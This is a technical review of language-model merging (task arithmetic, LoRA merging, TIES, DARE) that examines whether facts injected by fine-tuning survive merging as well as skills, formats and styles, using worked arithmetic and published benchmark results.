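# Whether model merging preserves injected facts as well as skills and style

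## What model merging does and how facts, skills and styles are told apart

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. People mostly merge copies of a single language model that different people have trained further for different purposes, such as arithmetic, Japanese or writing code. The merged network is no larger than one copy and takes no more compute to run, and it requires no further training. In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) estimates that merging produced roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models.

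Most of this work concerns abilities, but a newer proposal treats trained weights as a place to store information. *Mostly Reading* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes banks of small add-ons, one per document, from which a system would merge the ones a task requires. Such a bank is useful only if particular facts survive merging, and it is unclear whether they survive as well as abilities and styles of answering do. The comparison is also confounded, because a fact usually sits in just one of the merged models, while a habit such as answering briefly may sit in all of them. If a merge loses facts but keeps habits, the cause could be the kind of content or just the number of models that hold it.

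### The merge formula

A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The common model from which all the fine-tuned copies start is the base model, and the update is what fine-tuning changed: the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called this difference a task vector and showed that one can add, scale and subtract such vectors to change what a model does. In its general form the merge is:

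merged weights = base weights + (w₁ × update₁) + (w₂ × update₂) + … + (w_N × update_N)

Each w is a merge weight, the number by which an update is multiplied before it is added.

A model with only two weights can illustrate merging. Let the base model be (1.0, 2.0). Fine-tuning turns copy A into (1.8, 2.0) and copy B into (1.2, 1.4), so A's update is (+0.8, 0) and B's is (+0.2, −0.6). With both merge weights at one half, the combined update is (+0.5, −0.3) and the merged model is (1.5, 1.7). Both copies raised the first weight, and the merge raises it by the average of the two amounts. Only B changed the second weight, and the merge loses half of that change. This loss is called dilution, and with ten models instead of two it would be nine tenths. Raising both merge weights to 1 restores B's full change to the second weight, but the first weight now rises by 1.0, more than it did in either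 copy. Such an overshoot can cause interference, the loss that occurs when other updates change the same outputs.

Ilharco and colleagues settled this trade-off by choosing the merge weight that did best on held-out data. They also used negative weights, which subtract an update instead of adding it. Subtracting an update trained on toxic comments cut the toxic share of a GPT-2 model's output from 4.8% to 0.8%.

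Merging works even though a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. The usual explanation is that the merged models start from the same base. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, note that models fine-tuned from one base tend to be joined by straight paths through weight space along which the error stays low, so a point between them is still a working model. Adding updates also requires that they mostly do not interfere with each other. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), describes this as an assumption that the updates are nearly perpendicular, and warns that the weights can still interact in ways that vector addition does not predict.

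### LoRA adapters

An update for a large model is as big as the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) froze the base weights and trained two thin matrices, B and A, beside each chosen weight matrix. Their product, BA, is the update. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, the two together hold 65,536. The shared dimension, 8 here, is the rank. On GPT-3, with rank 4 and only some of the matrices adapted, the file stored for each fine-tuned version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. Adding BA to the base weights after training lets the adapted model run at the base model's speed.

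Since BA is an ordinary update, the merge formula applies to it directly. Merging the A and B factors separately is a mistake because it adds untrained products. For two adapters, (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) contains the wanted products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, but also B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which pair one adapter's outputs with the other's inputs.

Merging can also get the scale wrong. Multiplying each factor by 1/N before taking the product shrinks every adapter's own update to 1/N² of its trained size instead of 1/N. Pulici and colleagues made this mistake in their code. Their merged adapters achieved 82% of the dedicated adapters' score at four documents and 62% at 32. They attributed this smooth decline to merging itself until correcting the scale removed it. At the correct scale, the stray cross terms did little damage in their setting. This is a reason to be cautious about any report that facts fade as the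 number of adapters grows, unless it states how the factors were combined.

### Averaging, TIES, DARE and KnOTS

Plain averaging sets each weight to its mean across the N fine-tuned models. This is the merge formula with every merge weight set to 1/N. It needs no data or tuning. As in the toy example, if only one of ten models makes a change, a tenth of that change remains after averaging.

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) traced part of the damage to small, unimportant changes that water down important ones, and to changes of opposite sign that cancel. Its method first trims each update, keeping the largest entries (typically the top 20%) and setting the rest to zero. Trimming alone barely affected the specialists tested. The method then chooses a sign for each weight by summing the remaining entries across models and taking the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only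 the nonzero entries with that sign and adds the result to the base model after optional scaling. Suppose three models changed one weight by +0.6, +0.4 and −0.5. The total is positive, so TIES discards the −0.5 and averages the other two to get +0.5, whereas a plain average of all three would give +0.17.

If only one model in ten changed a weight enough for the change to survive trimming, the merge keeps that change at full size because there are no others to average it with. If several other models moved the same weight in the opposite direction by a larger total, the sign election removes the first model's change.

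DARE, short for "drop and rescale", works on each update before the merge. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set a random fraction p of an update's entries to zero and multiply the rest by 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.9, about one entry in ten survives and becomes ten times larger. The rescaling leaves a layer's expected output unchanged, and the actual output stays close to it because it is a sum over many weights. Yu and colleagues could remove 90% and sometimes 99% of the entries with little harm to fine-tuned models, though the method fails on the larger updates left by continued pretraining. The thinned updates are then merged by averaging, TIES or another rule. At p = 0.9, two updates both keep a given entry only about 1% of the time, so they seldom change the same weight. DARE does not prevent dilution, because averaging N updates afterwards still multiplies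 each one by 1/N.

KnOTS, from *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024), uses a matrix factorisation to express several LoRA updates in one shared set of directions, then merges them in that shared form with a method such as TIES.

### Facts, skills and styles

An injected fact is a specific association, such as a footballer's birthplace, that the base model lacked and that fine-tuning put into the weights. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) use a workable test for whether the base model lacked a fact. They asked a small Llama model 1,931 questions about named entities, each with eight possible answers, and set aside the 1,107 it got right. For each of the other 824, they trained an adapter on Wikipedia passages about the entity, and they kept the 639 adapters that made the model choose correctly. Because the base model had got these questions wrong, each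 adapter they kept must have changed something. The test is not very strict, though, since a base model counts as lacking a fact even if it ranked the correct answer a close second.

A skill is a procedure that applies to many inputs, including ones that were not in the training data, so the natural way to test it is on new inputs. Examples are sorting favourable reviews from unfavourable ones and finding the answer to a question in a passage. Rahamim and colleagues compared their single-fact adapters with 81 skill adapters, each trained on one language task and at least 99% accurate on that task's test questions.

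A style or format is a pattern in how a model answers, whatever the topic, such as using one short phrase, a letter from A to D, a cheerful tone, or a stable personality.

These definitions work for clear cases, but they leave open whether fine-tuning for a skill teaches the skill at all. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training mainly selects the format in which it uses them. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews supporting work, including findings that about a thousand examples can be enough and that fine-tuning mostly shifts the probabilities of stylistic words. Other results show that many tasks need a good deal of fine-tuning before performance levels off. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the two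 sides disagree partly because the dispute has lacked precise definitions of "knowledge" and "capabilities".

This unresolved dispute affects how to interpret merging experiments. If a skill adapter mostly strengthens something the base model could nearly do, the skill may survive even though merging dilutes the adapter's update. An adapter for a fact that is new to the base model has to supply the whole association. So if an experiment finds that skills survive better than facts, the reason may be that the base model had already partly learned the skills but not the facts, rather than any general difference between skills and facts.

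Facts, skills and styles are harder to tell apart in tests of a professional domain. A medical exam question may require a model to recall a drug's side effects (a fact), infer the drug's likely role from the patient's symptoms (a skill), and reply with one letter (a format). A wrong answer does not show which of these was missing. *MedXpertQA* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level questions, describes medicine as closely combining knowledge and reasoning, and notes that the widely used MedQA test includes questions that need only knowledge.

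Questions in biomedical benchmarks lean towards recall. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) used a trained classifier to sort questions from a range of these benchmarks and classed only 32.8% as reasoning. The figure is rough because the classifier relies on labels from MedXpertQA, which the study describes as expert annotations but MedXpertQA itself attributes to GPT-4o. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) similarly found that, in all but one of the medical comparisons it plotted, accuracy was more closely associated with a knowledge score than with a reasoning score. Still, a merged medical model that gains five points on such a benchmark may have kept its facts, or may only have kept the multiple-choice answer format.

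### Retention and recovered share

Researchers report how much survives a merge in two ways, and the two can give very different impressions of the same result. The first is retention:

retention = merged model's score ÷ specialist's score

The specialist is the model or adapter trained on the one document, fact or task under test. Ilharco and colleagues used this ratio, under the name normalised accuracy, to put easy and hard tasks on one scale. The other measure, which Pulici and colleagues report alongside retention, first subtracts what the base model could already do:

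recovered share = (merged − base) ÷ (specialist − base)

In an invented example, the base model scores 0.42, the specialist 0.51 and the merge 0.43. The specialist gained 0.09 over the base model and the merge gained 0.01, so the recovered share is 11%, and almost everything that fine-tuning added is gone. Retention is 0.43 ÷ 0.51, or 0.84, which makes the loss look modest, but even the untouched base model would have a retention of 0.82.

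Retention equals b + (1 − b) × recovered share, where b is the base model's score divided by the specialist's. The two measures are equal when the base model scores zero. The closer the base model's score is to the specialist's, the less retention drops when merging loses the specialist's gains.

Retention, the merged model's score divided by the specialist's, can differ between facts and skills even when merging preserves the same share of what each specialist gained. Suppose a skill test gives 0.60 for the base model, 0.80 for the specialist and 0.70 for the merge, while a test of new facts gives 0.05, 0.85 and 0.45. Each merge keeps half of its specialist's gain over the base model, but retention is 0.88 for the skill and 0.53 for the facts.

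The same effect may influence published comparisons. *MergeBench* (2025), a benchmark for merging models with different specialities, found that normalised performance was higher for larger base models, and consistently above 90% when the base had already been trained to follow instructions. This may well be because, as the paper suggests, strong models change less during fine-tuning. But a strong base model would raise the ratio in any case, because its score starts closer to the specialist's. Horoi and colleagues reported raw accuracy instead of the ratio because their specialists differed between experiments, so the divisor would have changed too.

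The recovered share is unreliable when the specialist's gain is small, because it is calculated by dividing by that gain. With a gain of 0.09, an error of 0.01 in the merged model's score changes the share by about 11 percentage points. The share can also fall below zero or exceed 100%, and it is hard to interpret without a margin of error. A comparison with joint training, in which one model learns from all the data together, can help show whether a low share comes from merging or from the amount one model has to learn.

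### Open-book and closed-book tests

The choice of test matters as much as the choice of ratio. An open-book test includes the source document in the prompt, while a closed-book test asks the same questions without it, so the answers have to come from the weights. A model can do well on an open-book test because it has learned the document's content or because it is good at finding answers in a supplied text, and the score does not separate the two. Fine-tuning on questions about one document may store its content in the weights, but it also gives the model practice at extracting short answers from a supplied text, a skill that works on any document.

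Pulici and colleagues showed how large the second part can be by training adapters on questions and answers about an article while withholding the article itself. They used 150 Wikipedia articles and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct answer. With the article in the prompt, the base model scored 0.504 and adapters trained on the full article scored 0.822. Adapters trained without the article scored 0.773, achieving most of the same improvement over the base model.

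Removing the document does not fully fix this. On closed-book questions phrased like the training questions, the adapters trained without the article scored higher than those trained with it (0.426 against 0.399). Pulici and colleagues attribute this to practice at producing answers in the expected form. They therefore added a cloze probe, which restates each held-out fact as a sentence with one blank and supplies no document. No adapter had been trained on the facts in that form. On this probe, the adapters trained with the article recalled more than the base model (by 0.094) and those trained without it recalled less (by 0.132), which is the order a test of stored content should give. The choice of test also affects the results for merges, which recovered far more of the specialists' advantage open-book than on the cloze probe.

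### Surviving alone, surviving together, and being usable

"Do facts survive merging?" combines three questions that need different experiments. One is whether a given fact survives, which can be tested by merging its adapter with others and asking the merged model about that fact. Rahamim and colleagues do this repeatedly with randomly drawn adapters and call the average result the adapter's mergeability score. A perfect score means that the fact survived every merge, but the score doesn't measure what happened to the other adapters.

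Requiring several facts to survive together is a stricter test than checking each one separately, because the same merged weights have to yield all of them. If each of ten facts independently survived 90% of merges, all ten would survive together in only about a third of merges. A document bank needs its facts to survive together, and the average survival rate for single facts can be high even when they don't.

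Whether a merged model can combine the facts that survive is a separate question. Suppose one adapter stores that Mara Lind works for the firm Oskell, and another stores that Oskell is based in Turku. The merged model might answer a question about either fact correctly but still fail when asked which city Mara Lind's employer is based in. To answer in one step, it has to retrieve the firm's name internally and use it to look up the city, but neither adapter's training required using the two facts together.

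## Theoretical reasons why averaging may weaken facts more than habits

Suppose a developer trains N adapters, each on questions and answers about a different document. Each adapter learns the facts of its own document, while all of them learn to answer in one short phrase. Each update can then be written as a sum:

updateᵢ = shared part + own partᵢ

The shared part is the change that this kind of training produces whatever the document, and the own part is the rest. Averaging the N updates gives:

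average update = shared part + (own part₁ + own part₂ + … + own part_N) ÷ N

The shared part appears N times in the sum, so dividing by N returns it to its original size. The part specific to each document appears once, so it shrinks to 1/N of its original size. With four documents, the merged model gets the whole habit of answering briefly but only a quarter of the change that stored each document's facts.

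This arithmetic is the same for facts and habits. Content that k of the N updates hold in the same form keeps k/N of its size. A cheerful tone that only one adapter learned belongs to that adapter's own part, so it shrinks to 1/N of its size, as would a fact that only one adapter learned. A fact that every document mentions belongs to the shared part and keeps its full size.

The own parts also interfere with one another. If they point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, so the combined length of the other N − 1 grows only with the square root of their number. Pulici and colleagues use this to estimate the size of one document's update relative to the rest of the merge as 1/√(N − 1), which falls from 1.00 with two documents to 0.20 with 25.

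### Why recall can fail suddenly

A language model gives every candidate next word a score, called a logit, and in most factual tests it outputs the word with the highest score. Suppose that in the base model the correct answer trails a wrong answer by 2 logits, and that the update that teaches the fact raises the correct answer by 6 relative to the wrong one. The specialist model then scores the correct answer 4 higher. Averaging with one other update halves the gain to 3, so the correct answer still leads by 1. Averaging with three others cuts the gain to 1.5, so the correct answer trails by 0.5 and the model outputs the wrong one.

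In general, if the base model's deficit is g and the update adds a, the merged model's lead is a/N − g. The fact survives as long as N is below a/g, which is 3 in this example. If every update contained a habit with the same g and a, the habit would keep its lead of 4 at any N.

The model's top answer can change abruptly even though the update shrinks smoothly. Going from two merged updates to four reduces the correct answer's lead by only 1.5 logits. If the correct answer had only one competitor, its probability would drop from 73% to 38%, and a test scored only on the top answer would go from right to wrong. Even if every fact fails this abruptly, the average score over hundreds of facts may decline gradually, because facts have different deficits and gains and so fail at different values of N.

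The example assumes that logits change in proportion to the update and that the other updates don't affect the gap between these two answers. Neither assumption holds exactly in a real network. If each of the three other updates moved the gap by about 1 logit in a random direction, their combined effect at a merge weight of one quarter would typically be about 0.4 logits. That is enough to change which answer wins when the gap is small, but it is much less than the 4.5 logits lost to dilution.

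### Why summing does not rescue the facts

Adding the updates without dividing by N restores each specialist's own part to full size, so the fact in the example leads by 4 again, but it also makes the shared part N times as large as in any specialist. If the shared part raised the logit of a short answer by 6 in each specialist, the sum of ten updates would raise it by 60, and the merged weights would lie far from any that training had produced. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) merged adapters that a separate network had generated from documents. They found that summing the adapters made question-answering scores collapse, fastest for the adapters that were most alike.

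A merge weight w between 1/N and 1 is a compromise that scales each update's own part by w and the shared part by w × N. For any w, an own part is N times weaker relative to the shared part than it was in its specialist. The fact in the example needs a merge weight above one third. With four updates, a weight of 0.4 is enough and makes the shared part 1.6 times its normal size, which the model may tolerate. With 30 updates, the same weight makes the shared part 12 times its normal size.

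In principle, merging could avoid this weakening by adding the shared part once and each model's unique part at full strength. This would require a separate estimate of the shared part, and the unique parts could still interfere with one another.

### What theorems about merging guarantee

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, proved a related result for a very small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It has one layer, and each task is to label an input according to which of two opposite patterns occurs more often in it. They add the first task's update at full weight and the second's at a merge weight λ. The relation between the tasks is a number α, which is 1 for identical tasks, 0 for unrelated ones and negative for conflicting ones. If α is not negative, the merged model performs both tasks well whenever

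λ ≥ 1 − α + β

where β is a small constant. An unrelated task thus needs a merge weight of about 1. A task with α = 0.8 needs only about 0.2, because the first update already supplies most of what it requires. For conflicting tasks they found no suitable weight.

They also tested the idea on an image model that sorted coloured digits into odd and even. The best merge weight for the second task was 1.4 when the tasks were unrelated and 0.2 when they were aligned. At those weights, accuracy on the second task was 5.7 points below the specialist's for unrelated tasks and 3.2 points below for aligned ones.

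If unrelated facts behave like unrelated tasks, averaging even two updates lowers the merge weight below the level covered by the theorem's guarantee. The facts may still survive, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The fact in the logit example survived at a weight of one half. Detecting a majority pattern is also very different from recalling a birthplace.

Crisostomi connects merging to joint training. If each specialist takes one gradient descent step on all its data at once, its update is the direction that reduces its loss fastest, multiplied by the step size. Adding these updates gives exactly the same weights as one step of joint training. After more steps, the two diverge by an amount that depends on the curvature of the loss.

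This equivalence suggests why joint training might store facts that a merge loses. The first joint step, like a merge, strengthens what the documents have in common much more than any single fact. But once further joint training has taught the model to answer briefly, that habit no longer contributes to the loss, and later steps can go towards the facts the model still gets wrong. A merge has no later steps in which to correct those facts. Pulici and colleagues' specialists went over their eight training examples about a thousand times, far beyond the single step for which the equivalence is exact. The explanation remains an inference, because Crisostomi's proof covers plain gradient descent and not the adaptive optimisers that developers normally use for language models.

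### The scale error in LoRA merging

Averaging LoRA's B and A factors separately weakens the own parts far more than averaging the finished updates does. For N adapters, the product of the two averages is:

(1/N²) × (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_N A_N) + (1/N²) × (all products BᵢAⱼ with i ≠ j)

The second bracket holds the N(N − 1) cross terms. With eight adapters, each document's update in the first bracket is scaled to one sixty-fourth of its trained size instead of one eighth. With two updates, the fact in the logit example survives a correct average but would not survive this one, because its gain would be 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, too little to overcome a deficit of 2.

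Unequal merge weights produce the same error. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), which merges two adapters for grading text, shows this for weights λ and 1 − λ. Mixing the factors before multiplying them gives the two updates weights of λ² and (1 − λ)², and adds cross terms weighted by λ(1 − λ). The result equals the intended merge only in special cases, such as when one weight is zero or both adapters have the same factors.

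The error can also affect habits. The N trained products together supply only 1/N of the shared part, and how much the cross terms restore depends on how similar the adapters' factors are. If the factors are identical, all N² products are equal and their average is the original update.

Computing each product BA before averaging avoids both the wrong scale and the cross terms. Dividing each factor's sum by √N instead of N corrects the scale but keeps the cross terms. Pulici and colleagues report that the linear merge in PEFT, a widely used adapter library, does the equivalent. A third method concatenates the factors into one larger adapter, which avoids cross terms but multiplies the rank by N.

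Cross terms may behave differently for facts and habits. Pulici and colleagues cite a comparison on eight image tasks in which cross terms lowered performance by about ten points, far more than in their own document merges. They suggest that the drop was smaller for documents because the document adapters had all come to respond to similar input directions, but they have not tested this. A cross term would then partly repeat the change that every adapter already makes.

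### Weight matrices as associative memories

The logit example treats each fact as a number that an update adds. Research on associative memory describes how a weight matrix could produce such a number. The model represents a question internally as a list of numbers, the key k, and the answer as another list, the value v. The matrix stores the association as the product vkᵀ, and it stores several associations by adding their products:

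W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by the first key retrieves the first value, plus a portion of every other value in proportion to how much its key overlaps with the first:

Wk₁ = (k₁·k₁)v₁ + (k₂·k₁)v₂ + (k₃·k₁)v₃ + …

If the keys are perpendicular, every term but the first is zero. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces the construction to work by Kohonen in 1972 and lists experiments in which transformer layers behaved like this kind of memory.

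Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, calculated how many associations a matrix can store. They gave each item a random direction and counted a fact as recalled if the correct answer scored higher than all the others. A d × d matrix can then store roughly d² associations, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with only d if all keys must be perpendicular. The stored products overlap, which is called superposition, but recall still works because the correct answer only needs the highest score. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can answer every question in an artificial fact-recall task if its size grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

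If such a memory held only the merged associations, averaging would not change which answer scores highest, because multiplying the matrix by one quarter would reduce every answer's score by the same factor. Dilution matters because the base weights stay at full strength, including whatever makes the base model prefer a wrong answer. In the logit example, the gain of 6 shrinks as N grows, but the deficit of 2 stays the same.

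Interference comes from overlapping keys. Suppose one adapter stores the city where a company is headquartered and another stores the city where it was founded. If the two keys are unit vectors with an overlap of 0.3, asking about the headquarters also retrieves the founding city at 0.3 of its strength. A few such overlaps are harmless, but many can add up to more than the correct answer's lead over the alternatives.

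Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the size of this disturbance for knowledge editing, in which a developer writes new facts directly into a weight matrix, one after another. The disturbance to a stored fact is a sum over the other edits, each multiplied by the overlap between its key and the stored fact's key. They measure the overlap after whitening, a rescaling that evens out the directions most common among the model's keys. The sum is certain to be zero only if the rescaled keys are perpendicular, and otherwise the disturbances accumulate. They found overlapping keys in every layer of GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and several Llama models. Most overlaps were close to zero, a minority were large, and larger models had less overlap.

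Merging differs from this kind of editing in two ways, with opposite effects. Averaging multiplies the disturbances by 1/N along with everything else, while successive edits add theirs at full strength. But an editor computes each new edit from the current weights, while merged adapters are each trained from the base model without accounting for the others.

The same picture suggests how a habit could end up in the shared part. Prompts in one training format share elements, such as the word "Answer:" before the reply. If every adapter attaches a similar change to the key for that element, the N changes add up, and dividing by N leaves a change of about the original size. There is no similar reason to expect the keys for facts from different documents to coincide.

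### Measured angles between updates

The cosine of the angle between two updates measures how closely they align, and is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Yang and colleagues measured this for adapters that each stored a different passage from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They fine-tuned some adapters by next-word prediction on the passage and others on questions and answers about it. Two further sets came from Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE, systems in which one shared network reads a document and directly outputs an adapter.

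| Source of the adapters | Base model | Mean cosine | Share of energy in the strongest direction | Length of an average of ten updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word training | Gemma2-2B | 0.005 | 0.6% | 0.32 |
| Next-word training | Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.32 |
| Question-answer training | Gemma2-2B | 0.014 | 1.5% | 0.34 |
| Question-answer training | Qwen3-8B | 0.025 | 2.6% | 0.35 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Gemma2-2B | 0.144 | 15.5% | 0.48 |
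| SHINE | Qwen3-8B | 0.888 | 88.8% | 0.95 |

The energy column gives the share of the updates' total squared size that lies along a single direction. For 500 perpendicular updates of equal size, it would be 0.2%. The last column is calculated from the mean cosine, assuming all updates have length 1. The average of ten perpendicular updates has length 0.32, so averaging removes most of what the fine-tuned adapters changed. The average of ten SHINE adapters is almost as long as a single one.

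Pulici and colleagues obtained a similar result with their 150 Wikipedia adapters, each trained on an article with questions and answers. The mean cosine over all 11,175 pairs was 0.0066, and every pair lay between 0.004 and 0.013, so even adapters for closely related articles were almost perpendicular. They averaged the cosine layer by layer, while Yang and colleagues computed it over the whole update, so the figures are not exactly comparable.

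These figures fit the decomposition. Question-answer training, which trains every adapter on the same task, produced higher cosines than next-word training, and generating the adapters with a shared network produced much higher ones. A small cosine does not show that fine-tuned document adapters have almost nothing in common.

A model with three weights illustrates why. Suppose one update is (1, 5, 0), another is (1, 0, 5), and every relevant input is (1, 0, 0). Both updates change the output by 1, but their cosine similarity is only 0.04 because most of their length lies in directions in which the inputs are zero. Their average, (1, 2.5, 2.5), also changes the output by 1, so averaging fully preserves the shared behaviour even though the updates are nearly perpendicular.

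LoRA makes this situation likely. Each adapter's A factor starts from its own random values, which limit the input directions the adapter can respond to. Pulici and colleagues calculate that two adapters trained on identical signals would have a cosine of only about 0.0018 if their A factors stayed near those starting values. The observed cosine of 0.0066 is nearly four times as high, which indicates that the A factors had moved towards common input directions. The cosine does not measure how much behaviour the adapters share. An adapter trained on one article supplied most of the open-book improvement on another, despite the tiny cosines.

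A high cosine is also a poor measure of shared content. If SHINE's updates were equal in length and had a cosine of 0.888 with one another, the part unique to each would be about a third as long as the whole update. SHINE's updates are about 25 times as long as those from next-word training on the same base model, so the unique part would be several times as long as an entire update from that training. That leaves plenty of room for facts about individual passages.

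The inference from geometry to function is therefore untested. The measurements show how large a component the updates share, but not that this component carries the habits while the remainder carries the facts. One direct test would be to subtract the average update from each adapter and check whether the answering habit disappears and the facts remain. The available evidence that geometry predicts the results of merging is discouraging. When Pulici and colleagues merged 200 pairs of adapters with TIES, they detected no relation between the distance between two updates and the change in accuracy, although the changes were so small that there was little to predict.

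### What the theory predicts

If the decomposition describes function as well as geometry, merging more updates should damage facts before it damages habits that all the updates share. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) partly supports this. It merged only the adapters for documents that a question drew on, which rules out choosing the wrong adapter as a cause of any loss, and performance still fell steadily as the number of adapters rose from one to five. However, it used TIES rather than plain averaging, and it attributes the decline to dilution or interference without separating the two. A full test would also need to score a shared habit in the same merged models.

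Averaging should also weaken a style that only one update contains. This prediction distinguishes the decomposition from the simpler idea that facts are inherently fragile. If a cheerful tone from one adapter in ten survives averaging while a fact from another disappears, the number of updates containing each cannot explain the difference. The comparison is fair only if the base model lacks the tone and the fact to a similar degree and training improves both by similar amounts.

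The same condition applies among facts, because the survival limit of a/g depends on the base model's deficit as well as the strength of the update. With a gain of 6 logits, a fact that trails by 0.5 in the base model should survive averages of up to eleven updates, while one that trails by 4 should fail when merged with a single other update. Both specialists would answer correctly before merging, so the difference could not be predicted from their scores alone.

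## How well task skills, answer formats and personality traits survive merging

If merging erases a newly learned fact, this shows that facts are more fragile than skills, formats and traits only if those survive the same kind of merge. How much a merge weakens a behaviour depends mainly on the merge weight and on how many of the merged updates contain that behaviour. Published skill merges vary widely in both. Some combine five specialists in different subjects, while others average hundreds of adapters that may all have learned to answer questions.

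### Five specialists in one model

*MergeBench* started from four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. It trained five specialists from each of these eight base models, one each for mathematics, coding, languages other than English, following precise instructions, and refusing harmful requests. The training sets ranged from about 6,000 examples for languages to more than 590,000 for mathematics. *MergeBench* then merged each set of five specialists with eight methods and averaged retention over the five skills.

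The table gives the results for three of the methods. Task arithmetic here uses one merge weight for all five updates, chosen from ten values on separate validation tasks. Localize-and-Stitch trains a mask to select the entries of each update that matter most for its task, and merges only those. The last column gives the merged model's score on unrelated tests as a percentage of the base model's.

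| Base model | Retention, plain average | Retention, task arithmetic | Retention, Localize-and-Stitch | General ability, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 66% | 70% | 77% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-trained | 90% | 90% | 90% | 103% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57% | 73% | 75% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-trained | 94% | 94% | 96% | 93% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 89% | 91% | 93% | 80% |
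| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-trained | 98% | 105% | 100% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 85% | 92% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-trained | 89% | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Mean | 83% | 87% | 90% | 91% |

The retention percentages, which average 83%, include what the base models could already do, so they don't show how much of each specialist's improvement survived. Retaining 83% of the improvement alone would be impressive, because plain averaging reduces anything that only one specialist learned to a fifth of its size. One Gemma model's retention of 105% illustrates the problem with the percentages. A merge can beat its specialists if they help one another, or if averaging undoes damage from fine-tuning on one subject.

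The base model mattered more than the merging method. Plain averaging retained 57% on the pretrained Llama-3.2-3B and 94% on its instruction-trained version, even though the specialists for both were trained on the same data. Part of that difference may come from the instruction-trained version's higher starting score. *MergeBench* describes retention on the larger pretrained models as consistently above 90%, but its full results for Llama-3.1-8B range from 79% to 92%, and only two of the nine variants tested exceed 90%.

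Joint training generally produced better scores on the five skills than merging did, especially when the tasks did not conflict and the data were balanced. But the jointly trained models lost more of the base model's other abilities. *MergeBench* tested these with questions on general knowledge, reading comprehension and biomedical research, and with translation from French. Smaller merge weights preserved more of them, because they keep the merged model closer to the base. The two larger pretrained models lost the most, perhaps partly because their specialists were trained with a learning rate five times that used for the smaller models.

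The high scores on general knowledge show only that the updates did limited damage to facts the base model had already learned. Merging leaves the base weights at full strength but can shrink the update that encodes a new fact, so these scores are not evidence that injected facts survive.

Two other studies suggest that skill merging is less reliable outside such controlled conditions. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026), a study of customer support models, found that merging several specialist models did not match joint training, and that merging four specialists instead of three did not raise the average score. Hitit (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged models fine-tuned for goals that could overlap or conflict, with twelve such models for each of four base models. Across sixteen benchmarks, merging methods designed to reduce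 interference typically brought no notable improvement over the base model.

### Dilution without interference

Merging a specialist with its own base model multiplies the specialist's update by the merge weight and adds no other update, so it isolates the effect of dilution from that of interference.

*Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* reports results for Qwen models of several sizes merged at reduced weights. At a merge weight of 0.5, models with at least 4 billion parameters lost no more than 2.6 points on the tasks they had trained for, and the 9-billion-parameter model improved. Lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.3 cut the average score across five models from 57.1 to 49.7 on public tasks and from 62.3 to 57.5 on the company's internal tasks.

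A skill should behave this way if its update is stronger than necessary. The fact in the logit example also survived at half strength and failed at a quarter. The customer-support skills had a similar margin, so their survival at half strength does not distinguish them from strongly trained facts.

### One skill among many adapters

Public adapters are a harsher test because there are enough of them to dilute any one skill almost completely. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) collected 958 adapters that users had published for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. It also trained an adapter for each of 62 tasks, using 100 examples per task. Averaged over the tasks, the base model scored 0.467 and the adapter trained for each task scored 0.657.

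| Merge by plain averaging | Without the task's own adapter | With the task's own adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 30 adapters | 0.496 | 0.536 |
| All public adapters | 0.495 | 0.496 |

Including the task's own adapter in an average of 30 raised the score by 0.040, about a fifth of the 0.190 it adds when used alone. Including it in the average of all the public adapters made almost no difference. So a skill found in only one adapter also disappears when averaging dilutes it enough.

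At 30 adapters, a thirtieth of the update still produced a fifth of the improvement, so the loss was less than proportional. This may be because some of the improvement came from learning how to present an answer, and a small update could be enough to teach that to a model that nearly did it already. The public adapters also differ in rank and training, so merging them with equal weights does not give them equal influence on the result.

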